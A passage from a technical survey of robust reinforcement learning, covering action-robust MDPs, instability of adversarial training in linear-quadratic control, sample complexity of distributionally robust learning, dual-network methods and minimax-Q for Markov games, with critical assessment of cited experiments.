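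The second observation is harder to square with earlier work, some of it by one of the same people. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor (2017), in *Deep Robust Kalman Filter*, had already combined robust MDPs with neural networks, in work that Tessler and colleagues don't cite. They modified the deep Q-network, a method that applies Q-learning to a neural network. Their robust version moves the estimate of Q(s,a) towards

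r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′),

where an older copy of the network supplies the values on the right, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. This is the robust Bellman update with a network in place of the table.

A second algorithm, Deep-RoK, also tracks how uncertain each of the network's weights is. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating changing quantities from noisy measurements, to make larger corrections to the more uncertain weights. The filter requires a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with only 10,000 weights needs 100 million entries.

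Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor tested both algorithms on Cart-Pole, where the planner balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The pole's length ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 metres and the cart's mass from 0.1 to 7 kilograms. In each episode they built the uncertainty set from five randomly drawn values of each quantity. An ordinary network, trained only with a 0.5-metre pole and a 1.5-kilogram cart, did well near those values and badly at more extreme ones. The robust network did well over a wider range, and Deep-RoK did well over the widest.

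The extension to neural networks therefore worked as an algorithm, at least on a problem with four state variables and two actions, but there was still no guarantee that repeated updates would approach the best robust policy. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor proved only that each Deep-RoK update minimises a certain error measure, provided that the noise and the weights follow normal distributions. They also assumed that the uncertainty set was known.

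No such theorem could hold for every network, because linear approximation is a special case and can already make robust value iteration diverge. Any guarantee needs further conditions on the network, the data or the uncertainty set, which theorists began to work out in 2020. The second observation was therefore fair in 2019 as a claim about guarantees, but it was already out of date as a claim about algorithms.

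### An adversary that sometimes takes over

Tessler and colleagues proposed perturbing the planner's actions instead of the transition probabilities. In their first model, the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the planner's chosen action takes effect with probability 1−α, and the adversary's action takes effect with probability α. The adversary's intervention resembles a sudden push. The planner needs only the number α, because the adversary chooses from the MDP's own actions.

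The value of each state then satisfies

v(s) = (1−α) max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] + α min over b of [ r(s,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b) v(s′) ].

Because the planner's action appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second, neither player's best choice depends on what the other does in the current state. Neither gains by randomising or by moving second. Both players have optimal deterministic policies, and the update is still a contraction with factor γ.

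The model is also a robust MDP. When the planner picks a and the adversary picks b, the next state follows the mixture

(1−α) P(s′|s,a) + α P(s′|s,b),

and the expected reward is the same mixture of r(s,a) and r(s,b). The uncertainty set contains all the mixtures that the adversary can produce, including those from random choices of b. The adversary chooses separately in each state, so its choices in different states aren't linked. Within a state, it picks b without seeing a. The worst b is the same for every a, however, so a separate choice for each a would do no more damage. The rectangular theory therefore applies.

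The reward and the transition must come from the same adversary action. Tessler and colleagues write the set of rewards and the set of transitions separately, but an adversary that could choose from the two sets independently would be stronger. In the machine example, such an adversary could combine the lower reward of Service with the breakdown risk of Run.

With α = 0.1, the action-robust policy is still to run the machine. The adversary's most harmful action in the Working state is Service, and always running is worth about 74.7, compared with 75.2 without an adversary. The policy is the same for every α below 1, because the adversary can choose only between Run and Service and can't make Run more dangerous. If the true breakdown probability is 0.2, this policy earns 54.2, while servicing would earn 70.

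Action robustness suits robots better because a change in a robot's body often acts like a change in the forces on its joints. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle every kind of worst-case perturbation.

### An adversary that blends its action with the planner's

In their second model, the noisy action-robust MDP, actions are continuous and the robot carries out

(1−α)a + αb,

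where a is the planner's action and b the adversary's. This resembles a constant opposing force, such as the extra load on a heavier robot.

The two choices now interact, so the planner may have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues prove this with an example that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action carried out. Suppose α = 0.1 and the planner always chooses 1. The adversary then chooses −1, so the robot carries out 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. No other fixed action guarantees more.

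Suppose instead that the planner tosses a coin between 1 and −1. The adversary doesn't know which way to push, and the expected reward is

½(0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b².

The adversary can do no better than b = 0, so the planner is guaranteed 0.81. With γ = 0.9, this is a discounted total of 8.1 instead of 6.4. In the first model, the planner does not need to randomize in the same problem. It always chooses 1, the adversary chooses 0, and the expected reward is 0.9.

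### Policy iteration with a cautious adversary

For the first model, Tessler and colleagues give a policy iteration in which the planner always plays a best reply and the adversary changes gradually. Each round has three steps:

1. With the adversary's policy fixed, solve the resulting MDP to find the planner's best policy and its values v.
2. In each state, find the adversary's action with the lowest reward plus discounted value under v.
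3. Give these actions a weight of η in the adversary's new policy, and give the old policy a weight of 1−η.

With η = 1, this is the Hoffman–Karp method with the players' roles exchanged. For smaller η, the largest error shrinks each round by at least the factor

1 − η + γη.

To see why, let T be the full update for the game, with fixed point v\*. One more step against the adversary's old policy leaves v unchanged, and one step against the new actions gives Tv, which is no higher than v. One step against the mixture therefore gives the planner at most (1−η)v + ηTv, and further steps can only lower this. The new values can't fall below v\*, because the planner is replying to a known policy. The update therefore keeps the part of the error with weight 1−η and shrinks the part with weight η by the factor γ.

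A small η makes the method slow. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, it takes 44 rounds to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the error. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.99, and the same reduction takes 459 rounds, each of which requires solving a complete MDP. Tessler and colleagues expected the gradual version to be less sensitive to errors but left the analysis to later work. Such an analysis is difficult because a small change in the adversary's policy can cause a large change in the planner's best reply.

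The gradient of the value gives the same adversary actions as step 2, so a gradient step on a neural network can imitate the table update. In the blended model, however, improving the adversary requires solving a small minimax problem in each state, which a single gradient doesn't solve. Tessler and colleagues used the same training method for both models but called it a heuristic for the blended one.

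### Tests on simulated robots

The neural version builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. Tessler and colleagues added a third network for the adversary. They make N gradient updates to the planner's network for each update to the adversary's, as a rough substitute for solving the planner's MDP completely.

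They first tuned the method on Hopper, the one-legged robot. They tried α at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, several values of N, and three ways of exploring, with five random seeds for each configuration. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, with robot masses that hadn't occurred in training.

In the takeover model, performance peaked for α between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell on either side. The blended model often did well too, but small changes in the settings could radically alter its performance, with no clear pattern. Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for both. They gave the planner ten updates per adversary update in the takeover model and one in the blended model.

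They then used these settings on other MuJoCo robots without further tuning. In most cases both models did better than ordinary DDPG when the robot's mass changed or when random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones, but neither model was best in every case.

More surprisingly, both usually did better without any disturbance. Tessler and colleagues suggest that action robustness regularizes the network, keeping it from fitting its training data too closely. Better exploration may also explain part of the gain. On Hopper, the takeover model beat ordinary DDPG even without exploration noise of its own, because the adversary's interventions took the robot to states it wouldn't otherwise have visited.

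A further test separated these explanations by collecting data with the planner's actions alone, while still training for the robust objective. The blended model kept most of its gain, which therefore seems to come from the objective. The takeover model needed both the objective and the adversary's interventions during data collection for its gain.

On InvertedPendulum, training with the takeover model did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest this may be because settings tuned on Hopper don't suit a different task, or because an adversary with α = 0.1 is too strong for the planner to keep the pole balanced.

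Giving the adversary's network more updates made the result worse, which also contradicts the theory. In the takeover model, the order of the players makes no difference, so it shouldn't matter which player's network receives more updates. The planner's network then received fewer updates in the same training time, which may be the whole explanation. The stronger adversary may also have pushed training towards a poor policy from which it didn't recover.

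Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs require exact computation and that they can't ensure convergence with neural networks. In the blended model, the networks also choose actions deterministically, even though the best policy may be random.

They also call it a major advantage that the planner supplies only α instead of an uncertainty set. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because they found a good α by testing policies on robots with the wrong mass, which requires some idea of which masses to test.

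### The worst of three simulators

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, returned to uncertain transitions. Their uncertainty set consists of three simulators that differ in one physical quantity, such as the length of a robot's thigh. The planner acts only in the nominal simulator. For each recorded state and action, the method computes the next state in all three simulators and trains the critic towards the lowest of the three values. A "soft-robust" version uses their average.

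This makes the inner problem trivial, but the planner must be able to start every simulator from any recorded state. If the simulators are random, the lowest of three single samples is too pessimistic on average, because a sample can be low by chance. The uncertainty set is also rectangular, so the adversary may lengthen the thigh at one step and shorten it at the next.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested nine tasks, with five training runs of 30,000 episodes each. The robust policies did better than the ordinary ones on all nine, and the soft-robust policies on all but one. Three of the tasks were:

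| Task | Quantity changed | Values in training | Values in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Length of first pole | 1.0 to 1.05 m | 1.15 to 1.25 m |
| Cheetah Run | Torso length | 0.4 to 0.5 m | 0.3 to 0.35 m |
| Walker Run | Thigh length | 0.225 to 0.25 m | 0.35 to 0.4 m |

In seven of the nine tasks, all the test values lay outside the training range, so even an exact robust solution would have guaranteed nothing at those values. The results are evidence that planning for the worst of a few cases also helps in similar cases outside that set.

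The robust planner might have done better simply because it had seen more data or more varied data. Mankowitz and colleagues checked both explanations on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Training the ordinary planner on three times as many episodes didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Domain randomisation over the same three simulators also did significantly worse than the robust method. This comparison is useful because both methods used the same models and differed mainly in whether they took the average or the minimum across them.

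The choice of models still mattered a great deal. On the pendulum task, performance improved when the most extreme training value moved closer to the test values. On the cart task, moving the longest training pole to 3.5 metres, well beyond the longest test pole of 2.3 metres, reduced performance. The nominal simulator was always the one with the smallest value in the set, which often put it far from the test conditions. With a nominal simulator closer to those conditions on the cart task, the ordinary planner did about as well as the robust one.

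Mankowitz and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose such sets by hand, using their knowledge of the task. This supports the first observation of Tessler and colleagues, because a neural method for uncertain transitions existed but nobody had a systematic way to choose the transitions.

They also proved that their robust update is a contraction with factor γ. If each update has an error of at most ε in every state, the final policy loses at most 2γε/(1−γ)² after enough training. With their γ of 0.99, this bound is 19,800ε, and the method does not ensure that a network's error stays small in every state. The 2020 conference version of *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* adds a simulated robotic hand, on which the robust method also did better.

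The results of these studies are hard to compare. Pinto and colleagues changed mass and friction, Tessler and colleagues changed mass and replaced actions at random, and Mankowitz and colleagues changed the robots' dimensions. The three groups also used different learning algorithms, so their scores don't show which kind of adversary gives the most protection.

### When training in turns becomes unstable

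Training two players in turns can fail even in a small game. One example is the one-step matrix game with payoffs of 3 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, when each player switches to the best reply to the other's last choice. If the planner plays row 1, the adversary moves to column 2. The planner then moves to row 2, the adversary moves to column 1, and the planner returns to row 1. The cycle never ends, and neither player finds the random policy that secures 3/4.

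Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found a more dangerous failure in linear-quadratic problems, a standard model in control engineering. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the two players' actions, and the rewards are quadratic. Their example has a single number x as its state, with a planner's action u and a disturbance w. Written for rewards, it is

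x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with reward −x² − u² + 2.0736w².

There is no discounting. The planner wants to keep x near zero with little effort, and the adversary pays the planner for every disturbance. Suppose the players use u = kx and w = −ℓx. Each period then multiplies x by

2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ.

The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, k is about 5.50 and ℓ about 0.88, and the factor is about 0.36.

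If training starts from k = 4.6 and no disturbance, the factor is 0.63, so the system looks safe. With k fixed, the adversary gains by raising ℓ. As ℓ approaches 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and x hardly shrinks from one period to the next. The planner still loses about 9.5x² in every period, so the total loss grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no best reply, and its training drives the system into instability.

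A better starting policy isn't enough. With k = 6.6, the adversary does have a best reply, ℓ = −2.56, and the system remains stable. But when the planner trains against this fixed adversary, its reward per period is about (12.6 − k²)x². This is positive below k = 3.55, because the planner receives more reward from the adversary than it loses in penalties. The planner then gains from a large x, and its total reward grows without limit as k falls towards 2.92, where the system becomes unstable. A real disturbance would not give the planner this reward, so the planner has learned to exploit a feature of the training game.

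These failures occur with exact gradients and no neural networks, so better estimates wouldn't prevent them. They show that alternating training has no general guarantee, even in one of the simplest problems in control. They don't prove that the robots of Pinto and colleagues would fail, because the forces on those robots were limited, while x in this example can grow without bound.

Zhang and colleagues also give a method that does converge, provided it starts from a policy that keeps the system stable under the worst disturbance. After every small step by the planner, the adversary trains until it reaches its best reply, much as in Hoffman and Karp's method. Each policy the planner produces remains stable in the same sense, and after N steps by the planner the error is at most of order 1/N. To find a starting policy, they adjust an ordinary stable one until a standard measure of its sensitivity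 to disturbances is low enough. When they started from k = 4.6, this adjustment allowed even simple training with one update per player to converge quickly.

Later work on neural networks has also tried to restrain the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) points out that, when a system is hard to stabilise, training a powerful adversary is easier than training a stable policy. An adversary that is too strong can even make the final policy less robust, so the paper studies how to keep the system stable during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) treats training as a game in which a leader takes a follower's reaction into account. The method limits the adversary at first and makes the training conditions harder as the planner improves. The resulting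 policies did better than robust and ordinary alternatives in one single-agent task and one multi-agent task.

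## Learning robust policies from samples with neural networks, since 2020

Mankowitz and colleagues could find a worst case by direct comparison because they had three simulators and could start each one from any recorded state. Many planners have only transitions from one nominal model, such as those in a log of past decisions, and still want protection against models that produced none of the data. Since 2020, researchers have shown how neural networks can learn robust policies from such data, how much data a learner needs, and that some problems cannot be solved with any amount of it.

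### Why a single transition misleads

Ordinary Q-learning can learn from single transitions because the expected value of the next state is linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose the machine runs for one period, and the next state is either Working, worth 70, with probability 0.9, or Broken, worth 43, with probability 0.1. The values of sampled next states average 67.3, the nominal expectation.

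The worst case isn't linear in the nominal distribution, and over the Kullback–Leibler set with radius 0.044 it is 64.6. A learner that builds this set around one sampled next state gives that state a nominal probability of 1, and the adversary can't move probability to states whose nominal probability is 0. The set then contains a single distribution, and its worst case is the sample's own value. Over many samples these values average 67.3, so the learner gets the ordinary expectation instead of the worst case.

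With ten samples per estimate, the average falls to 65.3, still above the correct 64.6, and with 100 it comes within 0.05 of the correct value. The estimates are never too cautious on average, because the worst-case average is a convex function of the nominal probabilities, so its mean over noisy estimates of them is at least its value at the true ones. The same is true of total variation and chi-square sets.

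### Many samples from a simulator

The simplest remedy is to collect many samples at every state and action. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner that uses a simulator to draw N next states for each state-action pair. The learner treats the observed frequencies as the nominal model and runs robust value iteration. The radius of the uncertainty set stays fixed as N grows because it represents the difference between the simulator and the real system, whereas in Iyengar's sets it represented statistical error.

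Bounds from 2022 by Yang and colleagues, and by Panaganti and Kalathil, required a number of samples per pair that grew with the number of states, as Iyengar's confidence regions did. Shi and colleagues removed this growth with a leave-one-out argument. It handles the dependence of the values on the samples by comparing them with values computed without the data in question. Their bounds on the total number of samples grow only in proportion to the number n of state-action pairs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of ε in worst-case value, the orders are:

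| Problem | Samples needed | Relative to ordinary learning at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | n / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation set, radius ρ = 0.2 | n / ((1−γ)²ρε²) | 1/20 |
| Chi-square set, radius t = 1 | n / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 100 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms. Learning a robust policy with total variation sets never takes substantially more data than ordinary learning, and it takes less once ρ exceeds about 1−γ. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better.

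The saving arises because a total variation adversary makes all states more alike. From any state, it can move up to ρ of the probability to the worst state. If v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest robust values, then

v_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1−ρ)v_max + ρv_min] and v_min ≥ γv_min.

The highest and lowest robust state values satisfy v_max − v_min ≤ 1/(1−γ(1−ρ)). For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, they differ by at most about 4.8, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP. The value of a sampled next state is therefore much less noisy.

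Chi-square sets have the opposite effect because the adversary can multiply the probability of rare events. With t = 1, it can raise an outcome's probability from a nominal 1 in 10,000 to about 1%. The worst case then depends on an event that the simulator produces once in 10,000 draws on average. A total variation adversary adds the same ρ however rare the event is, so the learner doesn't have to measure such small probabilities.

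For chi-square sets, the upper and lower bounds of Shi and colleagues match only when the radius t is about 1. At other radii, they can differ by a power of 1/(1−γ). The lower bound keeps rising at very large radii and again exceeds the number of samples needed for ordinary learning when t passes about 1/(1−γ)³.

### Sets that single samples can handle

Another remedy is to choose a set whose worst case is linear in the nominal model. In a contamination model, the next state comes from the nominal model with probability 1−R, and the adversary picks it with probability R. The worst-case average is

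(1−R) Σ P̂(s′|s,a)v(s′) + R min over s′ of v(s′).

With R = 1/9, the machine breaks with probability 0.2 in the worst case, and the worst-case value is 64.6, as before. A sampled Working state now gives 8/9 × 70 + 1/9 × 43 = 67, and a sampled Broken state gives 43. The average over samples is exactly 64.6, so one sample is enough for an unbiased update. Wang and Zou used this model in 2021 for a robust form of Q-learning.

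The drawback is an unrealistic adversary, which can move the agent from any state to the worst one in the whole model. If the worst state is a permanent failure worth 0 and rewards are never negative, the second term disappears. The robust problem is then an ordinary MDP with a discount factor of γ(1−R), so its solution is a policy that gives less weight to future rewards.

### A second network for the dual variable

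Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, kept the total variation set and removed the bias through duality. They assumed that the model has a fail-state, which yields no reward and which the process never leaves, such as a robot that has fallen and can't get up. With nonnegative rewards, no state is worth less. The worst-case average is then

max over η ≥ 0 of [ (1−ρ)η − Σ P̂(s′|s,a) max(0, η − v(s′)) ].

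For a fixed η, the bracket is linear in the nominal probabilities. If a running machine can also fail permanently, ρ = 0.1, and the Working and Broken states are still worth 70 and 43, the best η is 70. A sampled Working state then gives 0.9 × 70 = 63, and a sampled Broken state gives 63 − 27 = 36. The average is 60.3, the correct worst case, in which the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from Working to failure.

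The best η has a simple meaning. It is the value that the next state exceeds with probability ρ, or more loosely, the threshold above which the adversary removes outcomes. The threshold differs between state-action pairs, and solving for each one separately is impossible in a large model. Panaganti and colleagues instead train a function g(s,a) to predict it, by minimising the average over the recorded transitions of

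max(0, g(s,a) − v(s′)) − (1−ρ)g(s,a).

If g can take any value at each pair, minimising the average also minimises each pair's expected loss. This loss is the standard one for quantile regression, apart from a term that doesn't involve g.

Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, starts with Q equal to zero and repeats two fits:

1. Set v(s′) to the highest current Q-value in s′, and fit g to the loss above.
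2. Fit a new Q by least squares to the targets r(s,a) + γ[(1−ρ)g(s,a) − max(0, g(s,a) − v(s′))].

In the experiments, neural networks represent both functions. The learner can train on any fixed dataset sampled from the nominal model, so it needs neither a simulator nor samples from the other models in the uncertainty set.

Panaganti and colleagues also proved a guarantee for general classes of functions, F for Q and G for g. After K rounds on N transitions, the policy's worst-case value, averaged over starting states, is within

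γᴷ/(1−γ)² + √C(√(6ε₁) + γε₂)/(1−γ)² + [16/(ρ(1−γ)³)] √(18C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N)

of the best possible, with probability at least 1−2δ. The first term is the error from stopping after K rounds and the last is the sampling error. In the middle term, ε₁ measures how badly F can fail to represent the robust update of one of its own members, and ε₂ does the same for the thresholds in G. Mandal and colleagues needed a similar condition on linear features.

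The constant C measures how well the data cover the problem. The bound assumes that, in the nominal model, no policy visits any state-action pair more than √C times as often as the pair appears in the data. Apart from the extra factors for ρ and G, the number of samples required is comparable to that for ordinary learning from a fixed dataset. The factor 1/ρ makes the bound worse as the uncertainty set shrinks towards an ordinary MDP. This is probably due more to the proof than to the problem itself, because the tabular bound of Shi and colleagues does not grow in this way.

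The tests used CartPole and the one-legged Hopper, with 20 runs for each result. On CartPole, the researchers changed the force of the push and replaced some actions at random. The robust method did better than fitted Q-iteration and a deep Q-network, and about as well as a "soft-robust" network trained on data from several models. On Hopper, they changed the stiffness of the leg joint. The robust method's reward hardly fell at first, then declined more slowly than the ordinary methods' rewards. It also did better than the soft-robust method. These results support using a second network, although the tests measured performance under chosen disturbances, not the worst-case value in the theorem.

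### States that the data never reach

The fail-state also addresses a coverage problem. Suppose a running machine could catch fire. This never happens in the nominal model, but a total variation adversary with ρ = 0.1 can move 10% of the probability to the Fire state. There the planner must choose between two extinguishers, only one of which works. Fire is worth 40 with the right one and 0 with the wrong one. With the other next states still worth 70 and 43, the worst-case average for Run is 64.3 with the right extinguisher and 60.3 with the wrong one.

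A learner that trains only on the nominal machine never sees a fire. However long it trains, it can only guess which extinguisher works, because its data would look the same whichever one did. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this difficulty support shift, because the worst model gives positive probability to states that have zero probability under the nominal model.

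The paper measures learning by robust regret, which sums the worst-case value lost in each episode compared with the best robust policy. If a learner approaches the best policy, its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The paper proves that without assumptions about the problem's structure, every online learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes in the worst case.

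For total variation sets, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* avoids this result by assuming that the lowest possible value is zero. If the machine can also fail permanently, the adversary does at least as much damage by causing that failure as by causing a fire. The choice of extinguisher then no longer affects the worst case for Run, so the learner doesn't need to know which one to choose. Under this assumption, the paper gives a sample-efficient algorithm. For discounted problems, the paper also covers sets that limit the ratio between each probability and its nominal value, which also rules out unseen next states.

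The assumption is natural for a walking robot, but it makes the adversary severe. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary can cause permanent failure with a probability of up to 20% in each period, so a process may last only five periods on average. Planning against it therefore gives little weight to later periods.

Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets exclude unseen next states by construction, but rare ones still pose a similar difficulty, because a learner must wait for one to occur before it can estimate how much the adversary could gain from it.

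### Online learning with general function classes

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extended the dual method to a learner that gathers its own data in episodes of H periods. The learner must decide where to explore instead of relying on a fixed dataset, which would have to cover the problem already.

The algorithm keeps every value function in F whose squared robust Bellman error on the data so far is close to the minimum. In each episode, it picks the remaining function with the highest value at the starting state and follows the corresponding policy. If that value is correct, the policy is good; otherwise, the episode tends to produce data inconsistent with the function, and the algorithm discards it. A dual function from G, fitted to the same data, replaces the inner problem in each update.

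The guarantee depends on a number d called the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. The Bellman error of a function in F is the function minus its robust update. A new policy is informative if some function has a small average error under each earlier policy but a large one under the new policy. The dimension d is the length of the longest possible sequence of informative policies, so when d is small, large errors are detected after few policies.

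Over K episodes, the regret is at most of order

√(dH²B²K),

apart from logarithms, which include the size of F and G, and the error of the dual functions. The number B bounds the dual loss, and for total variation it is of order H·min(H, 1/ρ). The average regret per episode falls as 1/√K, and the number of states doesn't appear in the bound.

This generality makes the result weaker in the tabular setting. There, d and log(|F||G|) both grow with the number of state-action pairs, so the required data grow with the square of that number, while the best specialised method needs data only in proportion to the number itself. The bound for Kullback–Leibler sets can't hold for small radii. It is proportional to the square of the radius, so it would require almost no data near a radius of zero, where the problem is ordinary learning and still needs data.

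The theorem also needs strong assumptions. F must contain the robust update of each of its members, G must approximate the best dual functions, and the dual loss must be bounded. For total variation, the model must also have failure states. Ghosh and colleagues bound d for tables and linear features, but not for neural networks. They acknowledge that, without suitable structure, online learning from complex observations can be exponentially hard even in ordinary problems.

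### The CartPole comparison

The algorithm in the theorem searches over all functions that fit the data, which is impractical for neural networks. For CartPole, Ghosh and colleagues therefore trained a simpler version with two Q-networks and a dual network. It explores by taking random actions, all the time at first and 5% of the time later. They trained each configuration for 500 episodes with three random seeds, then tested it with random actions, weaker pushes or a different pole length.

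The robust agent did better than the ordinary neural methods under all three kinds of disturbance. With a 30% chance of a random action, it earned nearly twice as much reward as a deep Q-network. Its reward stayed near the maximum of 500 for poles between a quarter and twice the normal length, whereas the best ordinary method earned between about 330 and 480. The researchers used the results to tune one setting separately for each kind of disturbance, which may have favoured their method.

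Ghosh and colleagues also compared the neural agent with OPROVI-TV, a tabular method that solves the robust Bellman equations exactly for a given radius. With ρ = 0.6, the neural agent's average return was about 100% to 400% higher when 30% to 70% of actions were random, 100% to 300% higher under large reductions in force, and typically 150% to 300% higher when the pole's length changed. They conclude that a small network can closely track, and often outperform, the exact tabular solution.

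These returns are poor evidence that the network solves the robust problem. No method can beat an exact robust planner on worst-case value, so the comparison must be measuring something other than worst-case value. CartPole's state is also four continuous numbers, so a tabular planner is exact only for a discretized version of the task.

The large radius may explain much of the difference. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step. If the adversary can send 60% of the probability to failure in every step, no policy's worst-case value exceeds 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.4), or about 1.7. Keeping the pole up for 500 steps instead of ten then adds little to the worst-case value that an exact planner maximizes, so we should expect a low average return.

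The training rule, as printed, also differs from the theorem's. It minimises the square of

max(0, g(s,a) − v(s′)) − (1−ρ)g(s,a),

instead of the average of this expression. A dual network that always outputs zero makes the square zero, because values in CartPole are positive. The rule then adds the expression to the ordinary target, so with g at zero the update is that of ordinary Q-learning. Unless the code differs from the printed rule, some of the improvement could come from other features, such as using the lower estimate of the two Q-networks. Wider dual networks did improve the results, so the dual network had some effect, but the experiment doesn't show that this effect was the intended one.

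### Continuous states and a mixture of simulators

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, changed the uncertainty set instead. Their planner has K simulators, such as one each for low, normal and peak demand in a chain of warehouses. In each state, the adversary chooses a mixture of the simulators, with the same weights for every action. This makes the uncertainty set state-wise rectangular, so the planner may have to randomise.

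To evaluate a policy, the method repeatedly estimates the value of each action under each simulator while holding the adversary's weights fixed. It then gives more weight to simulators with low estimated values. If the adversary may choose any mixture, simulator k's weight in state s is proportional to

exp(−(weighted sum of past estimates for k in s)/λ),

where λ controls how quickly the weights change. The method computes these weights only for states it visits, so it never has to list a continuous state space. Averaging the estimates over all rounds gives the policy's worst-case value. An outer loop improves the planner's policy by solving a small matrix game in each visited state.

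Fixing the weights makes the expected next value linear in the simulators' probabilities, so single samples are enough to estimate it. It also reduces the update to that of an ordinary MDP, for which a linear fit is stable when the data come from the process being evaluated. Robust projected value iteration lacked this stability. The new method needs no limit on the discount factor or on how much the simulators differ.

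Li and colleagues proved that about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to evaluate a policy or to find a good one. No method can improve on this rate, because even ordinary MDPs need that many samples. The bound depends on the number of simulators mainly through its logarithm. If the adversary can vary a continuous quantity, such as the wind around a drone, the planner can sample K values of it, and the error falls as 1/√K regardless of the number of states.

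The set also avoids guessing a radius. Li and colleagues point out that engineers often know how far a physical quantity might change but not how large a divergence that change produces. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution and its mean rises from 1 to 2 customers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.39, but a rise from 100 to 101 gives only 0.005. A planner who knows that demand may rise by one customer can instead build a simulator for each case.

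The method uses linear features rather than neural networks, and the planner must have finitely many actions. The process must also settle quickly into its long-run behaviour under any pair of policies. The quality of the final policy depends on how well the features approximate the action values. Let e be the largest approximation error over all pairs of policies. The theorem does not guarantee a loss below 128e/(1−γ)³, even in the most favourable case, where all policies visit states equally often. For γ = 0.9 this bound is 128,000e, while no value exceeds 10, so the guarantee is informative only if e is below about 0.00008. Divergence and Wasserstein sets around a single nominal transition model remain future work.

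### Function classes and trained networks

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues found it unclear if and how robust planning with uncertain transitions could extend to nonlinear function approximation. Panaganti and colleagues showed how to do this for total variation sets, using a second network that learns the adversary's threshold. The guarantees are still conditional, because their theorem and that of Ghosh and colleagues apply to a class of functions, such as neural networks, only if the class satisfies the assumptions and the learner finds the best-fitting function in it.

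These conditions are hard to check for a trained network. Ghosh and colleagues defend their assumption about dual functions by noting that a wide network can approximate almost any function. But a larger class of functions needs more data, and gradient training may stop at a function that isn't the best fit, an error the theorems don't cover.

The theorem also requires far more data than the experiments used. The CartPole agents trained on at most 250,000 transitions. A network of the size that Ghosh and colleagues used for CartPole has 17,410 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the class contains 2 to the power of 557,120 functions, and with two such networks the logarithm in Panaganti and colleagues' bound is about 770,000. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.2 and perfect coverage (C = 1), the sampling error in the bound falls below 100, the largest possible value of any policy, only after about 10¹⁹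 transitions.

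## Two-player games with too many states to list, from 1994

The adversary in a robust MDP is imaginary, but in Shapley's game it is a second player whose actions the learner can observe, which makes some of the learning easier. But the learner also has to distinguish every combination of the two players' actions, and each update requires solving a matrix game. Since 1994, researchers have worked toward handling games with too many states for a table, starting with tables learned from play and then using linear features and neural networks.

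### Minimax-Q

In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted Q-learning to Shapley's game. The learner stores a number Q(s,a,b) for each state and pair of actions. This is the value of playing a against b in state s if both sides play optimally afterwards. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the method, minimax-Q, makes two updates:

Q(s,a,b) ← (1−α) Q(s,a,b) + α [ r + γ v(s′) ]

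v(s) ← max over π(·|s) of min over b of Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a,b).

The learning rate α shrinks over time. The second line is the matrix game from Shapley's operator, which a linear program solves. Ordinary Q-learning uses a maximum in its place.

Unlike in most robust MDPs, a single sampled next state gives an unbiased update, because each adversary action b has its own stored value and the adversary minimises over these values only after the averaging over next states.

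Littman tested minimax-Q on a soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. Each player moves one square or stands still, and the two moves take effect in random order. A player who runs into the other loses the ball. Any fixed plan of attack fails against a defender who knows it, so the attacker has to randomise. The players' positions and possession of the ball give 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. Each state has 25 pairs of actions, so minimax-Q stores 19,000 values, compared with 3,800 for ordinary Q-learning. Training took a million steps, each of which required solving a linear program.

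Littman trained four policies and then held each one fixed while a new "challenger" learned to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

| Method and training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-built policy | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
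| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
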